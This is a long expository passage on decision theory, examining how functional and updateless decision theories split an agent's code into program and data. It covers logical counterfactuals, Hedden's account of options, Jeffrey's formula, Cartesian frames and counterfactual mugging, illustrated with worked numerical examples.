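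Real agents also only approximate the formula. Slepnev called his own algorithm completely impractical, and Soares and Fallenstein's version needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any program ever stops. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they are defining the best policy, not writing practical software. But Yudkowsky's reply identified "this computation" with the exact formula, and he admitted he didn't know what an agent should do if its output might differ from the formula's. The agent could treat "this computation" as its own approximation or try to approximate the original formula.

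Supposing a different output for an exact formula can give different advice from supposing a different output for code that approximates it. Say the formula would refuse any offer below 50, but a seller's code accepts 49. A buyer who simulates the code will predict that the seller accepts 49, while a buyer who solves the formula will predict a refusal. If the seller supposes a different output for the formula, only the second buyer's prediction has to change. If it supposes a different output for the code, the first buyer's prediction changes. The seller therefore has to decide which computation's output it is determining, which is close to the question Hanson asked.

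### Replacing the impossible supposition

Soares and Fallenstein said that no satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals existed and that it wasn't clear one was possible. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant still listed this among the major open problems in decision theory. They also wrote that an agent facing a copy of itself might think it controls one or both of them, depending on what it counts as "yourself". Some critics think the difficulty comes from asking the agent to suppose something impossible.

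Schwarz asks why functional decision theory needs the agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". This may be false, but it is possible, since other possible agents choose A. One of Schwarz's reasons for preferring a possible supposition is that mathematicians who suppose something false in order to refute it accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If functional decision theory worked this way, supposing that the theory recommends two boxes would imply that box B is empty, that it holds a million, and that it holds a round square.

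Proof-based agents partly answer this, because they can't normally derive the contradiction for their own actions. Schwarz doubts that the difference between truth and provability helps, and spurious proofs suggest that he is at least partly right. He also points out that if an agent supposes a mathematical falsehood while remaining certain of basic arithmetic, its probabilities are no longer coherent, since basic arithmetic may logically rule out the supposition. Functional decision theory also doesn't specify whether supposing a different output for one problem changes the outputs for other problems.

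His Procreation case shows that the two suppositions can have different consequences. An agent knows that having children would make its life miserable. It also has reason to believe that its father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the agent would probably never have existed, and it values existing even in misery. Functional decision theory therefore recommends having children. If the agent instead supposes only that it is the kind of agent who doesn't have children, its father's choice need not change.

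Schwarz's supposition doesn't involve a program, so it doesn't require a split between program and data. But an agent using it still has to decide what to hold fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, supposing "I am the kind of agent who cooperates" bears on the other player's choice only if the agent also holds fixed that its twin is the same kind of agent. If the twins have different thresholds, the agent needs to know whether that difference makes them different kinds of agent.

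Jessica Taylor has proposed two other ways to avoid logical counterfactuals. One is to deny that there are any facts about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The agent works out only what necessarily follows from each action and picks the action with the highest guaranteed expected utility. This is close to what a proof-based agent already does, and it was acknowledged in the discussion of her proposal that such an agent would probably still need to play chicken. One critic suggested using conditional probabilities instead and treating them as basic, so that they remain defined even for actions the agent is certain not to take.

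Taylor also proposes letting the source code vary with the policy. If the agent considers an action that its actual code wouldn't return, it supposes that its programmers wrote different code. They could have done so, which means the supposition involves no contradiction. It also stops the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. That proof relies on showing that the agent's actual code doesn't take the $10, but an agent considering the $10 now supposes that it has different code.

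The drawback is that the rest of the world may change too, since something must have led the programmers to write different code. Suppose an agent has learned over a long life that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. A critic argued that the most likely world in which its code goes right might be very unlike ours, and that going right might usually yield 100 there. The agent would then go right for a reason that has nothing to do with its actual situation. Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals are at least as strange, because they suppose that a perfect optimiser running fixed code picks an obviously worse option. Taylor admitted that the theory wasn't yet worked out, but argued that it was more likely to succeed because it doesn't begin with a contradiction.

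For the toy agent, this proposal treats the whole source code as something that could have been different. Suppose the agent considers refusing an offer of 60. Its owner might have set the threshold to 65, and then it would also refuse the other offers from 50 to 64. Or a programmer might have added an exception for offers of exactly 60, and then nothing else about the agent would change. If a buyer decides what to offer by predicting the agent's response to several prices, refusal can have a different value in these two cases, so the agent needs a way to decide which parts of its code to imagine changing.

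## The view that the split depends on what the agent controls

One commenter in the 2009 discussion of Hanson's post proposed that an agent's program is "everything that we can control fully and hold constant" across the situations in a problem, and its data is everything else. The commenter applied this rule to four problems and got a different split each time.

| Problem | Program | Data |
|---|---|---|
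| A game played with a memorised strategy | the complete strategy | the observations made since the game began |
| A company facing a market | everything that determines what the company does | what the company observes of the market |
| The same company with internal politics | one person's own decision-making | the market and that person's colleagues |
| A person who expects to procrastinate | the part of the mind that makes the plan | the outside world and the rest of the mind |

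In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a player might memorise the strategy "cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move". The strategy stays the same while the record of moves grows, so the strategy is the program and the record is data. This assumes that the player follows the strategy perfectly. A player who might lose their temper after a betrayal doesn't fully control their later moves, so less of the player can count as program, as with the procrastinator.

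The commenter concluded that whether something is program or data depends on how we reason about it and is "not a property of the object itself." For example, the same finance director is part of the program when we ask how their company should respond to a competitor, and part of the data when we ask how the sales director should get a budget approved.

This rule excludes both of Hanson's extremes. Nobody controls the laws of physics, so they can't be anyone's program. An agent's complete physical state changes from moment to moment, so nobody can hold it constant across situations, and it can't be the program either.

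The toy agent is less straightforward because we have to know who is deciding before we can apply the rule. If its owner is choosing a threshold for a week of offers, the owner controls the threshold and can keep it constant, so it belongs to the program. If the problem also includes the twin with a threshold of 45, the threshold varies and becomes data. If the agent is deciding, it finds the number 50 in its memory and can't change it. The threshold is then data even if it never varies, because the rule requires control as well as constancy.

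The commenter also suggested a shortcut, that anything we can fully model as a black-box function counts as program. This doesn't work by itself, because we could also model a market as a function from a company's prices to its sales. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), a paper on learning agents, defines an agent as a function from the history of an interaction to the probabilities of different actions, and an environment as a function from that history to the probabilities of different observations. If we swap the set of actions with the set of observations, every agent becomes an environment and vice versa. So we also need the idea of control to determine which side is the agent.

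### Whether causal decision theory needs a line too

Another participant saw nothing wrong with people's views of their own identity affecting their decisions. Someone who identifies with the whole universe might reasonably choose differently from someone who identifies with a single moment. A reply supporting Hanson accepted this for theories that describe how people behave, but argued that a theory of how agents *should* behave that gives identity a central role also needs a theory of which identity they should adopt.

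The counter-reply described earlier was that causal decision theory also needs a boundary, because without one a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma could choose among all four pairs of moves. The causal formula compares only the acts that someone lists, and nothing in it rules out listing all four pairs. Demski and Garrabrant argue more generally that standard theories maximise some function of the agent's action, and that we can't write down such a function until we have separated the action from the world that responds to it.

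Causal models of learning agents also start with a boundary, here between agent and environment. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this boundary determines which variables a model accounts for and which it treats as external. The boundary differs between agents. The environment can include other agents as well as wind and gravity, much as the sales director's colleagues became part of the data.

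A causal theorist can answer that listing an agent's acts requires much less than dividing its source code into program and data. To decide what the toy agent should do with an offer of 60, we need only the options "accept" and "refuse" and their effects. Those effects are the same whether the number 50 is stored in a variable or written into the comparison instruction.

The causal theorist can also explain why it is wrong to list all four pairs of moves. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) suggests that an agent can do something, in the sense relevant to decision theory, if some decision available to the agent would bring it about. A decision is available if the agent would have made it given some possible change in its beliefs and desires. In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, changing one player's beliefs and desires might change that player's move but wouldn't affect the opponent's, so the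 player can't choose the opponent's move.

I think this answer mostly succeeds, although Schwarz's test requires us to identify an agent's beliefs and desires. If the toy agent's threshold represents a desire, we can vary it, so refusing 60 is an available decision. If the threshold is fixed machinery, there is nothing to vary, so accepting is the agent's only option. Agents with many beliefs and desires will rarely cause this difficulty.

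A defender of functional decision theory can't use the same test to define the program. The test puts a twin's move outside a player's control, just like any other opponent's move. To include the twin's move, the defender has to vary the program that both players run instead of one player's beliefs and desires. But the commenter's rule defines the program as whatever the agent controls, so the defender would need to know what the program is before using the rule to identify it. A causal theorist avoids this circularity because causal control doesn't depend on which program anyone runs.

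### Professor Procrastinate and the problem of options

Philosophers disagree about what people control even in cases without copies or predictors. *Options as mentalia* (2026) observes that theories of choice usually begin with a well-defined set of options, and that few philosophers have asked where the set comes from. The best-known exception is a debate about a professor who procrastinates.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original case to Holly Smith, who published it in 1978. Professor Procrastinate receives a request to review a student's paper. If she agrees and writes the review, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student asks someone else and gets a second-rate offer. If she agrees but doesn't write the review, the student gets no offer. She is able to write it, but if she agreed, she would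 freely choose not to.

Let the three outcomes be worth 10, 5 and 0. Possibilists judge her options by what she *could* do afterwards, so they think she should agree. Actualists judge them by what she *would* do, so they think she should decline. The result depends on what we list as an option:

| Options | Best option |
|---|---|
| agree (0), decline (5) | decline |
| agree and write (10), agree and not write (0), decline (5) | agree and write |

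This resembles the commenter's example of someone who expects to procrastinate. If the split between program and data falls within the professor's mind, her later failure to write is part of the data, and she should decline.

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter defended actualism in 1986. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes them distinguishing evaluating options from selecting the right set of them, which "depends on exactly which question you want the answer to". They accept both that the professor ought to decline and that she ought to agree and write the review. She can't do both, but *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their argument that she can do everything she ought. She ought to decline only because she wouldn't write the review if she agreed. If she did agree and write it, that reason wouldn't hold, and she would have had no obligation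 to decline.

In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) replies that this works only for what someone ought to do given the actual facts. What the professor ought to do given her own beliefs depends on whether she now believes she would write the review. Writing it later can't change what she believes now, so she would still receive conflicting advice.

Hedden requires that the agent be able to take an option, that the agent believe this, and that any other agent with the same beliefs and desires have the same option. He illustrates these requirements with Jane, a hiker who reaches a raging creek. She is able to ford it, and doing so would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. It would be odd to call her irrational for turning back, or to give different advice to a duplicate who has the same beliefs but couldn't get across.

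Hedden concludes that an agent's options are the decisions it can make at that moment, such as deciding to ford the creek. The professor then has only one set of options, and the best is deciding to decline. This is a principled version of the commenter's rule that draws the line around the agent's present decision and leaves out even its later self. But it doesn't fit the commenter's example of a memorised strategy. Hedden denies that we can evaluate a sequence of actions for rationality, so a player can rationally assess the decision to adopt a strategy, but not the whole series of moves. An updateless agent fits Hedden's account even less, because it chooses outputs for inputs it may never receive.

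Agents may not fully control even their present decisions. Harry Frankfurt imagined a demon that watches someone's brain and intervenes if the person is about to make a particular decision. Hedden replies that the demands of rationality don't apply to such a person. Schwarz agrees that decision theory may not apply there, but thinks the possibility of such a demon shows that what an agent can decide depends on facts outside its mind. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, argues that because these cases are always possible, Hedden's requirements would leave nobody with any options. The commenter's rule has a similar problem if full control means control that nothing outside the mind could interrupt, because every agent's program would then be empty. The rule needs a weaker standard, such as control under the conditions assumed in the decision problem.

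### Jeffrey's theory and the partition of states

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of evidential decision theory that seems to avoid drawing any line between agent and world. An earlier theory by the statistician Leonard Savage represents an act as a function from states of nature to outcomes, so it needs acts and states to be separate. Jeffrey represents acts, states and outcomes all as propositions. As Schwarz quotes him, "the human agent is taken to be part of nature". The value of a proposition A is

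```
V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · V(A and S)
```

The sum runs over a *partition*, a set of mutually exclusive states S that covers every possibility. Any partition gives the same value. If we divide a state S into S1 and S2, its term in the sum simply divides too:

```
P(S | A) · V(A and S)  =  P(S1 | A) · V(A and S1)  +  P(S2 | A) · V(A and S2)
```

We can check this *partition invariance* in Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes.

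| Partition | Value of taking box B alone | Value of taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| box B is full, or empty | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000 | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 |
| the prediction is right, or wrong | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000 | 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 |

A formula that uses the unconditional probability P(S) isn't invariant in this way. It recommends taking both boxes, as causal decision theory does, if the states are "full" and "empty", but taking only box B if they are "right" and "wrong". Anyone who uses such a formula must therefore first choose the right partition, which Jeffrey's formula doesn't require. Causal theorists usually choose states that the act can't affect.

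The formula doesn't remove the need to identify the agent's options. Hedden points out that it assigns a value to any proposition, including the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. That proposition has a very high value, but nobody can now choose to make it true. Likewise, the toy agent's owner would value "the next buyer offers 500" above either accepting or refusing an offer of 60.

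Jeffrey therefore defined an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". Hedden reads Jeffrey and the philosopher David Lewis as counting anything an agent is in fact able to do as an option, which would include Jane's fording the creek. Schwarz thinks this is a misreading. On either reading, the definition depends on what the agent can make true, so it brings control back into the theory.

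The professor's case shows the limit of partition invariance. Under Jeffrey's formula, we can divide the states however we like without changing an option's value, but moving a feature from the states to the options can change what she should do. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that she would write the review if she agreed. If we treat writing and not writing as states, the value of agreeing is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, and she should decline. But if we list "agree and write" as an option, its value is 10, and she should choose it.

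In another example from Schwarz, the mistake is to include too much in an option's description. Someone is considering eating a berry that is a blueberry but, as far as they know, could be a poisonous tutsan berry. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that it is poisonous, and that eating a blueberry is worth 1, eating a tutsan berry −100, and eating nothing 0.

```
V(eat this berry)   =  0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−100)  =  −29.3
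V(eat a blueberry)  =  1
```

If "eat a blueberry" is an option, the formula recommends it, because describing the berry as a blueberry excludes the risk of poisoning. But the person can choose only whether to eat the berry, not what kind it is. Schwarz shows that causal decision theory gives the same bad advice when given the same option. The participants who compared the theories were therefore right that both established theories need to distinguish what the agent settles from what the world settles. But this distinction marks off an act, and neither theory needs to use it to divide the agent's code.

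Schwarz doubts that describing options as decisions, as Hedden does, is enough to draw this line. He borrows Jeffrey's example of a marksman who chooses between thousands of slightly different ways of holding his rifle. The marksman controls these differences but couldn't describe the decision to hold the rifle in one way rather than another. Schwarz therefore adds to the model of an agent a special set of option propositions, which correspond to its possible decisions without describing them. The options can then be as fine-grained as the marksman's control, but the set of options becomes a basic part of the model instead of being derived from something else.

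### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, provide a formal way to compare different lines between an agent and its environment. Given a set W of possible worlds, a Cartesian frame is

```
C = (A, E, ·)      where  ·  is a function from  A × E  to  W
```

A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of possible states of the environment, and a · e is the world that results from option a in environment e. We can write a frame as a table with a row for each option and a column for each environment. The entries can be utilities instead of worlds.

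Suppose we treat both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma as a single agent. That agent has four options, and the environment has only one possible state, e. The entries are player 1's payoffs.

```
Both players as one agent
                                      e
1 cooperates, 2 cooperates            2
1 cooperates, 2 defects               0
1 defects,    2 cooperates            3
1 defects,    2 defects               1
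```

Now we move player 2's choice from the agent to the environment. Garrabrant and colleagues call this *externalising*, and the reverse *internalising*.

```
Player 1 alone
                    2 cooperates      2 defects
1 cooperates             2                0
1 defects                3                1
```

Both tables contain the same four outcomes. In the first, the agent can select the outcome worth 3 to player 1. In the two-by-two table, player 1 can choose a row but not a column. Defecting is still better in each column, but it no longer guarantees a payoff of 3.

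We can also build a frame in which the agent is the program shared by two identical players. We start with the four-row table and delete the rows in which the players act differently, an operation that Garrabrant and colleagues call *committing*.

```
One program, two instances
                        e
both cooperate          2
both defect             1
```

The agent should now cooperate. The two-by-two frame can't represent this restriction, because a frame must assign an outcome to every combination of option and environment, including those in which identical players act differently.

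Frames also help separate important differences between splits from harmless ones. Garrabrant and colleagues count two frames as equivalent if deleting duplicate rows and columns makes them identical apart from labels. Suppose we list "accept, using the specialised rule" and "accept, using the interpreter" as separate options for the toy agent. If both lead to the same worlds, their rows are duplicates, and we can delete one. We would need to keep both if our description of the worlds recorded which code ran, for instance because a buyer cares how quickly the agent responds.

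The three frames for the Prisoner's Dilemma aren't equivalent, and the formalism provides no way to choose among them. It starts by assuming that an agent can freely choose from a given set of options. It also has no probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave for future work, so a frame alone can't represent an opponent who will probably, but not certainly, make the same move as the agent.

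### Whether relativity to a problem is arbitrary

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a choice of reference frame. Their frames are broader than Cartesian ones. They start from the view that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts to its inputs. They then argue that each of these properties depends on a further choice.

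They illustrate the boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. They also discuss a learning algorithm that uses a neural network, whose boundary we could draw around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers. They cite the computer scientist Nan Jiang's result that the best policy can depend on which boundary we choose.

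Their argument about adaptation is close to the dispute about program and data. A policy that gives different actions for different inputs is adaptive if we count any change in output as adaptation. But we can also see it as a fixed function that doesn't adapt, since it always gives the same action for the same input. The toy agent adapts to each offer only on the first view.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that several boundaries are plausible and that some results depend on which we choose. A choice is arbitrary only if we have no good reason to prefer one option over another. Abel and colleagues leave open how to select a frame, and mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so is useful.

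In the commenter's company example, each boundary has a good reason. The board can instruct both the sales and finance departments, so both belong to the program when the board asks what the company should do. The sales director can't instruct the finance director, so the finance director's choices are data when the sales director asks what to do. The board might correctly conclude that the company should launch a product, while the sales director, who expects finance to refuse to fund it, correctly decides not to spend a month preparing. These answers don't conflict, because the board and the sales director ask different questions and control different things.

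A split can also be wrong if the description of the problem leaves out something important. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss a difficulty that Savage raised about "small worlds", the simplified descriptions people use when making decisions. The best act in a simplified description may not be the best in a more detailed one. For example, the toy agent's owner might treat the buyer's offer as part of the environment, independent of the threshold, and set the threshold at 50. In a more detailed description, the buyer has read the code and offers exactly the threshold, up to 60. The owner would then earn 10 more by setting it at 60. We can criticise the original split by pointing to the missing detail, which would make little sense if the choice of split were arbitrary.

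Adding detail doesn't settle the case of identical players in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Even if the description includes both players' complete code and every physical fact about them, Player 1 should defect according to the two-by-two frame but cooperate according to the frame for one program. Unlike in the case of the board and the sales director, these are conflicting answers to the same question, "What should I do?", asked by the same player.

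The choice of frame changes what the player does and how much the player gets. Under relativity in physics, by contrast, a train's speed depends on the frame of reference, but observers in every frame agree on whether the train hits a car.

If we choose the frame that predicts best, we will probably choose the single-program frame, since it excludes outcomes that can't occur. A causal theorist can accept this frame's predictions and still deny that player 1 controls player 2's move. Moving a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather, even though the needle helps us predict it. Functional decision theorists would reply that neither a barometer nor the smoking lesion runs the agent's program.

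## How moving information between program and data changes a decision

The split between program and data can affect an updateless agent's calculation in two places. In McAllister's formula for version 1.1, the split determines which inputs a policy covers, and so which policies the agent compares. It can also affect the prior probabilities inside the mathematical intuition M. If a programmer moves a fact from an agent's data into its code, the fact may stop being an input, become certain under the prior, or both. These changes are easy to confuse because ordinary updating makes both at once. Two of Wei Dai's examples separate them.

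### Removing an input

Dai introduced version 1.1 in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* because of the following case. A predictor copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number, then chooses A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

If the number is an input, there are four policies.

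| Output for 1 | Output for 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two policies tie for best, so the program needs a fixed way to break ties, such as alphabetical order. Both copies run the same program, so both find the policy "A for 1, B for 2". Copy 1 then returns A, copy 2 returns B, and each gets $10.

Now suppose we use specialisation to write each copy's number into its code. This gives us two programs with no inputs, and each can only choose between A and B. If copy 1 thinks copy 2 will choose A with probability q, then A is worth 10(1 − q) to it and B is worth 10q. Copy 1 therefore needs to predict copy 2, which in turn needs to predict copy 1. If nothing favours either letter for either copy, they can choose at random. When both choose A with probability p, each expects

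```
10 × 2p(1 − p)
```

This is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals $5. Moving the number into the code halves the payoff but doesn't change the prior, since both copies certainly exist in either version.

The two programs could still get $10 if they had read each other's code and both followed a convention such as "the program with the lower number takes A". But this convention maps numbers to letters, so programs that follow it are using the numbers as data again.

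Keeping the number as an input isn't always enough to make the copies choose different letters. Version 1 also receives the number, but it looks only for the best output for that number and leaves the other copy's output to its mathematical intuition. Any reason to return A on input 1 seems to be an equally good reason to return A on input 2. In the discussion of Dai's case, one commenter showed that version 1 can still succeed with suitable beliefs. If the program is certain on input 1 that the other copy returns B, and certain on input 2 that the other copy returns A, the copies choose different letters and both beliefs are correct. The same is true if we swap the letters, though, and another participant objected that picking the beliefs that give the desired answer was cheating.

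LessWrong's entry on *updateless decision theory* describes a similar failure. Someone tosses a coin, shows the result to a version 1 agent, and offers it $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if it would have chosen differently after the opposite result. If it assigns probability q to choosing $10 after the opposite result, taking $10 is worth 10q and taking $20 is worth 20(1 − q), so it takes $10 when q is above 2/3. Version 1.1 compares whole policies and always takes $20.

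### Changing the prior

In counterfactual mugging, the decision depends on the prior probability of heads, h. This example uses the earlier numbers, with a perfect predictor and an agent that starts with $100.

```
pay:      h × 0  +  (1 − h) × 10,100
refuse:   100
```

With h = 1/2, paying is worth $5,050, as before. If we build "heads" into the prior, so that h = 1, paying is worth nothing and refusing is still worth $100. The agent pays as long as h is below 100/101, or about 0.990.

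Writing "heads" into the agent's code doesn't necessarily have the same effect. The agent could have the result in its code instead of receiving it as an input, but still score its options under the even prior.

| | Prior of 1/2 on heads | Prior certain of heads |
|---|---|---|
| "Heads" is an input | pay 5,050, refuse 100 | pay 0, refuse 100 |
| "Heads" is in the code | pay 5,050, refuse 100 | pay 0, refuse 100 |

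The rows are identical, so only the prior matters. This assumes that on tails the predictor still works out what the program containing "heads" would return. If she instead runs the agent's code as she finds it, on tails she runs a program containing "tails". Unless something else links the two programs, the "heads" program gains nothing by paying and should refuse under the even prior too.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an equivalent problem in which the opponent only has to understand how a player thinks. Alice receives a High or Low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars. If she never shows her card, Bob always answers 1/2 and she loses $0.25. If she shows only Low cards, she loses nothing on Low, but Bob infers that a hidden card is High and she loses $1, so her average loss is $0.50. Under the even prior,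 Alice should keep a Low card hidden. If we build "Low" into her prior, she should show it, because this reduces her loss from $0.25 to nothing.

MacAskill's critique of functional decision theory includes a much harsher case. An agent can take a Left box for free or a Right box for $100. A predictor who is wrong once in 10^24 cases has put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. The agent sees a bomb in Left. Suppose dying is as bad as losing L dollars. Under a prior that predates the prediction, a policy of taking Left on seeing a bomb has an expected cost of L/10^24, while a policy of taking Right costs about $100, so the agent should take Left unless L exceeds 10^26. If the prior already includes the fact that the bomb is in Left, taking Left costs L and the agent should take Right.

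MacAskill thinks taking Left is clearly wrong. Defenders of taking Left reply that agents with this policy almost never see a bomb. Both sides can accept the arithmetic, because their disagreement is about which prior the agent should use once it has seen the bomb.

### When the split makes no difference

Suppose, as in the earlier comparison of splits with priors, that the payoff in each situation depends only on the action the agent takes there, so the agent can choose each action separately. Let c be a fact that we might move, and let x be everything else the agent learns. The value of a policy is then

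```
EU(f)  =  Σ P(c, x) · u(c, x, f(c, x))
```

There are three ways to treat c:

- If c is an input, the agent maximises every term.
- If c is in the code, the program containing c controls only the terms with that value of c. The other terms are constants, so they don't affect its choice.
- If c is built into the prior, the terms with other values of c disappear, and the remaining probabilities all grow by the same factor. This doesn't change which action is best in any remaining term.

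All three splits therefore lead to the same action, except where actions tie or the prior gives a situation zero probability. For instance, an agent whose prior gives tails zero probability has no reason to prefer any action after seeing tails.

An urn example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* meets this condition. The urn contains five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability r that the ball will be red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. If the first ball is red, four of the remaining nine are red, so the expected score for the next answer is

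```
(4/9) log r  +  (5/9) log(1 − r)
```

This is highest at r = 4/9, which is also the answer an updating agent would give. The agent's answer after one sequence of draws doesn't affect its score after any other, so the agent should answer 4/9 whether the first draw is an input, part of its code, or built into its prior.

Counterfactual mugging doesn't meet the condition, and neither does the case of the two copies, where each payoff depends on both outputs. But different splits can lead to the same decision even when the condition isn't met. If the predictor in counterfactual mugging offered only $50 on tails, paying would be worth $75 under the even prior and refusing would be worth $100, so the agent would refuse with either prior.

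The same can happen with copies. Suppose an experimenter tells each of two copies which button to press, and both win $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing otherwise. If a copy assigns probability q to the other obeying, its expected winnings in dollars are 100 + 400q if it obeys and 100q if it disobeys. It should therefore obey for any value of q, even if its instruction is in its code.

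*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines when a causal agent that evaluates one action at a time can still follow the best overall policy. The agent uses a rule to assign a probability to being each of its instances, and assumes that it follows its existing policy everywhere else. The paper proves that if every copy or prediction reproduces the agent's choice exactly, there is a rule under which the agent has no reason to deviate from a policy that is best in advance.

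Other policies can also pass the test, because in this setting it checks only whether a small shift towards another action would help. Suppose the agent that is offered $10 or $20 ignores the coin and takes $10 with probability p. Its expected payoff is 10p² + 20(1 − p)². Always taking $10 passes because a small chance of taking $20 would mostly produce disagreements, but always taking $20 pays twice as much.

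### Information the agent has already processed

Garrabrant questioned how version 1.1 handles Dai's two copies, arguing that once copy 1 has seen its number, it can choose only its own output and shouldn't assume it controls copy 2's. He imagined a variant in which copy 1 dies if the letters match and copy 2 dies if they differ. Exactly one copy dies under any policy, so an agent that cares equally about both has no preference among the four policies. But if each copy cares only about itself after learning its number, the copies want opposite outcomes. Garrabrant said he would choose at random so that the other copy couldn't exploit him. In this variant, moving the number into the code also changes the utility function.

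A commenter replied that the agent can store its number unread, choose a policy, and only then read the number. If reading the number would change its preferences, the agent has even more reason to choose first, since a later self with different aims might work against its present aims.

The discussion ended with agreement to define the input as whatever information the agent hasn't yet received or processed, and to treat everything else it knows as part of its decision procedure's source code, where it may affect the agent's probabilities and utilities. The commenter's only reservation was that if these change, we should say a different agent has replaced the original.

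This definition gives a definite split at each moment, but the split moves as the agent reads. In Dai's case, the predictor announces the copy's number before explaining the rules. An agent that fully processes each sentence as it arrives would have its number in its code before it learned that there was anything to coordinate, and would expect $5. If it heard the rules first, it could choose a policy before reading its number and get $10. It seems wrong for the order of two sentences to make this difference. The agent could avoid the problem by asking what it would have chosen before it knew its number, but that would treat processed information as input, contrary to the definition.

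An agent can't leave everything unread either, because it has to read something to find out what problem it faces, unless its prior already covers that problem. Demski and Garrabrant give this as a general limit on updateless decision theory, which makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

The number of policies is also a difficulty. Suppose an agent sees one of two signals before each of ten choices between two actions. A policy must cover 2 + 4 + ... + 1,024 = 2,046 possible histories, so there are 2^2046 policies, which is more than 10^615. If the agent treats the first five signals as part of its code, only 62 histories remain, with about 4.6 × 10^18 policies. A practical agent will therefore be updateless about some information and update on the rest. Many degrees of updatelessness lie between updating on everything and updating on nothing, and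 each corresponds to a different split between program and data.

### Facts learned by calculation

An agent can leave an observation unread, but it is harder to avoid learning something by thinking. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, with even for heads and odd for tails. Before calculating the digit, an agent might give each possibility a probability of 1/2, and so favour paying. If it then calculates that the digit is even and M incorporates this result, the value of paying falls from $5,050 to nothing, even though the agent has received no new observation.

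The designer could treat the result of the calculation as an input and keep a prior from before the calculation. The designer must then decide which mathematical facts the prior should leave uncertain. This also makes M harder to define, because a prior that gives probability 1/2 to a false statement of arithmetic must also give probability below 1 to some of the steps that refute it. An ideal reasoner who knew every digit from the start would never have had an even prior.

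One argument for paying is based on other cases of the same kind. If 1,000 predictors each use a different digit, and half of the digits are even, an agent that always pays loses $50,000 and gains $5,000,000. The reply in one forum discussion was that this argument brings other problems into the decision. An agent that faces only one predictor and knows the digit can't gain from those other problems.

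### Drawing the line around common knowledge

Nesov has proposed a different way to choose the degree of updatelessness, which is to draw the boundary around the common knowledge of the parties trying to coordinate. Common knowledge is what all of them know, know that the others know, and so on. He argues against drawing the boundary around one agent's decision algorithm because it is unclear what that algorithm already knows and what its policy takes as input.

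Nesov calls a decision procedure built from this common knowledge an *adjudicator*. It belongs to no single party, but each party can let it influence what they do. The adjudicator chooses a policy, and each party applies that policy to whatever else they know. The parties need to leave out enough information that the adjudicator can coordinate them, but include enough that it can reach a decision with the time and memory available. Different groups will therefore need to draw the boundary between what they include and what they leave out in different places.

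For Dai's copies, the rules and the existence of copies 1 and 2 are common knowledge, but "I am copy 1" is not. Each copy's number is therefore an input, and each copy gets $10 regardless of the order in which the predictor explains things. In counterfactual mugging, the agent that sees heads and its counterpart in the tails case share knowledge of the rules but not of the result of the toss. The result is therefore an input, and the agent pays.

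The decision can be the opposite when it depends on a digit of pi. If all the parties have calculated the digit, it is common knowledge and becomes part of the adjudicator, so the agent refuses.

A problem from the forum discussion shows why this is uncomfortable. One agent wants paperclips and another wants staples, and a digit of pi determines which of them controls the universe. The agent in control can make 10^10 of its own product or hand over control, in which case the other makes 10^20 of its product. Before either calculates the digit, agreeing to hand over control gives each an expected 5 × 10^19 of its product, compared with 5 × 10^9 if the agent in control would keep it. Once they know the digit, the one in control has no reason to hand it over. Both therefore expect to do worse if they will learn the digit before deciding. A participant who had defended using the shared digit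 changed position more than once and ended up unsure what the agents should do.

The proposal also requires a list of the parties and what they know about each other. Suppose the toy agent and its twin both know that one of them has a threshold of 50 and the other 45. The adjudicator can then contain the rule for comparing an offer with a threshold and take each agent's threshold as an input. If the toy agent has never heard of the twin, they have no common knowledge of each other, and no adjudicator covers both. The split between program and data therefore depends on what the agents know about each other, even if the decision rule and thresholds in their source code stay the same.

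### Whether an agent would keep its own split

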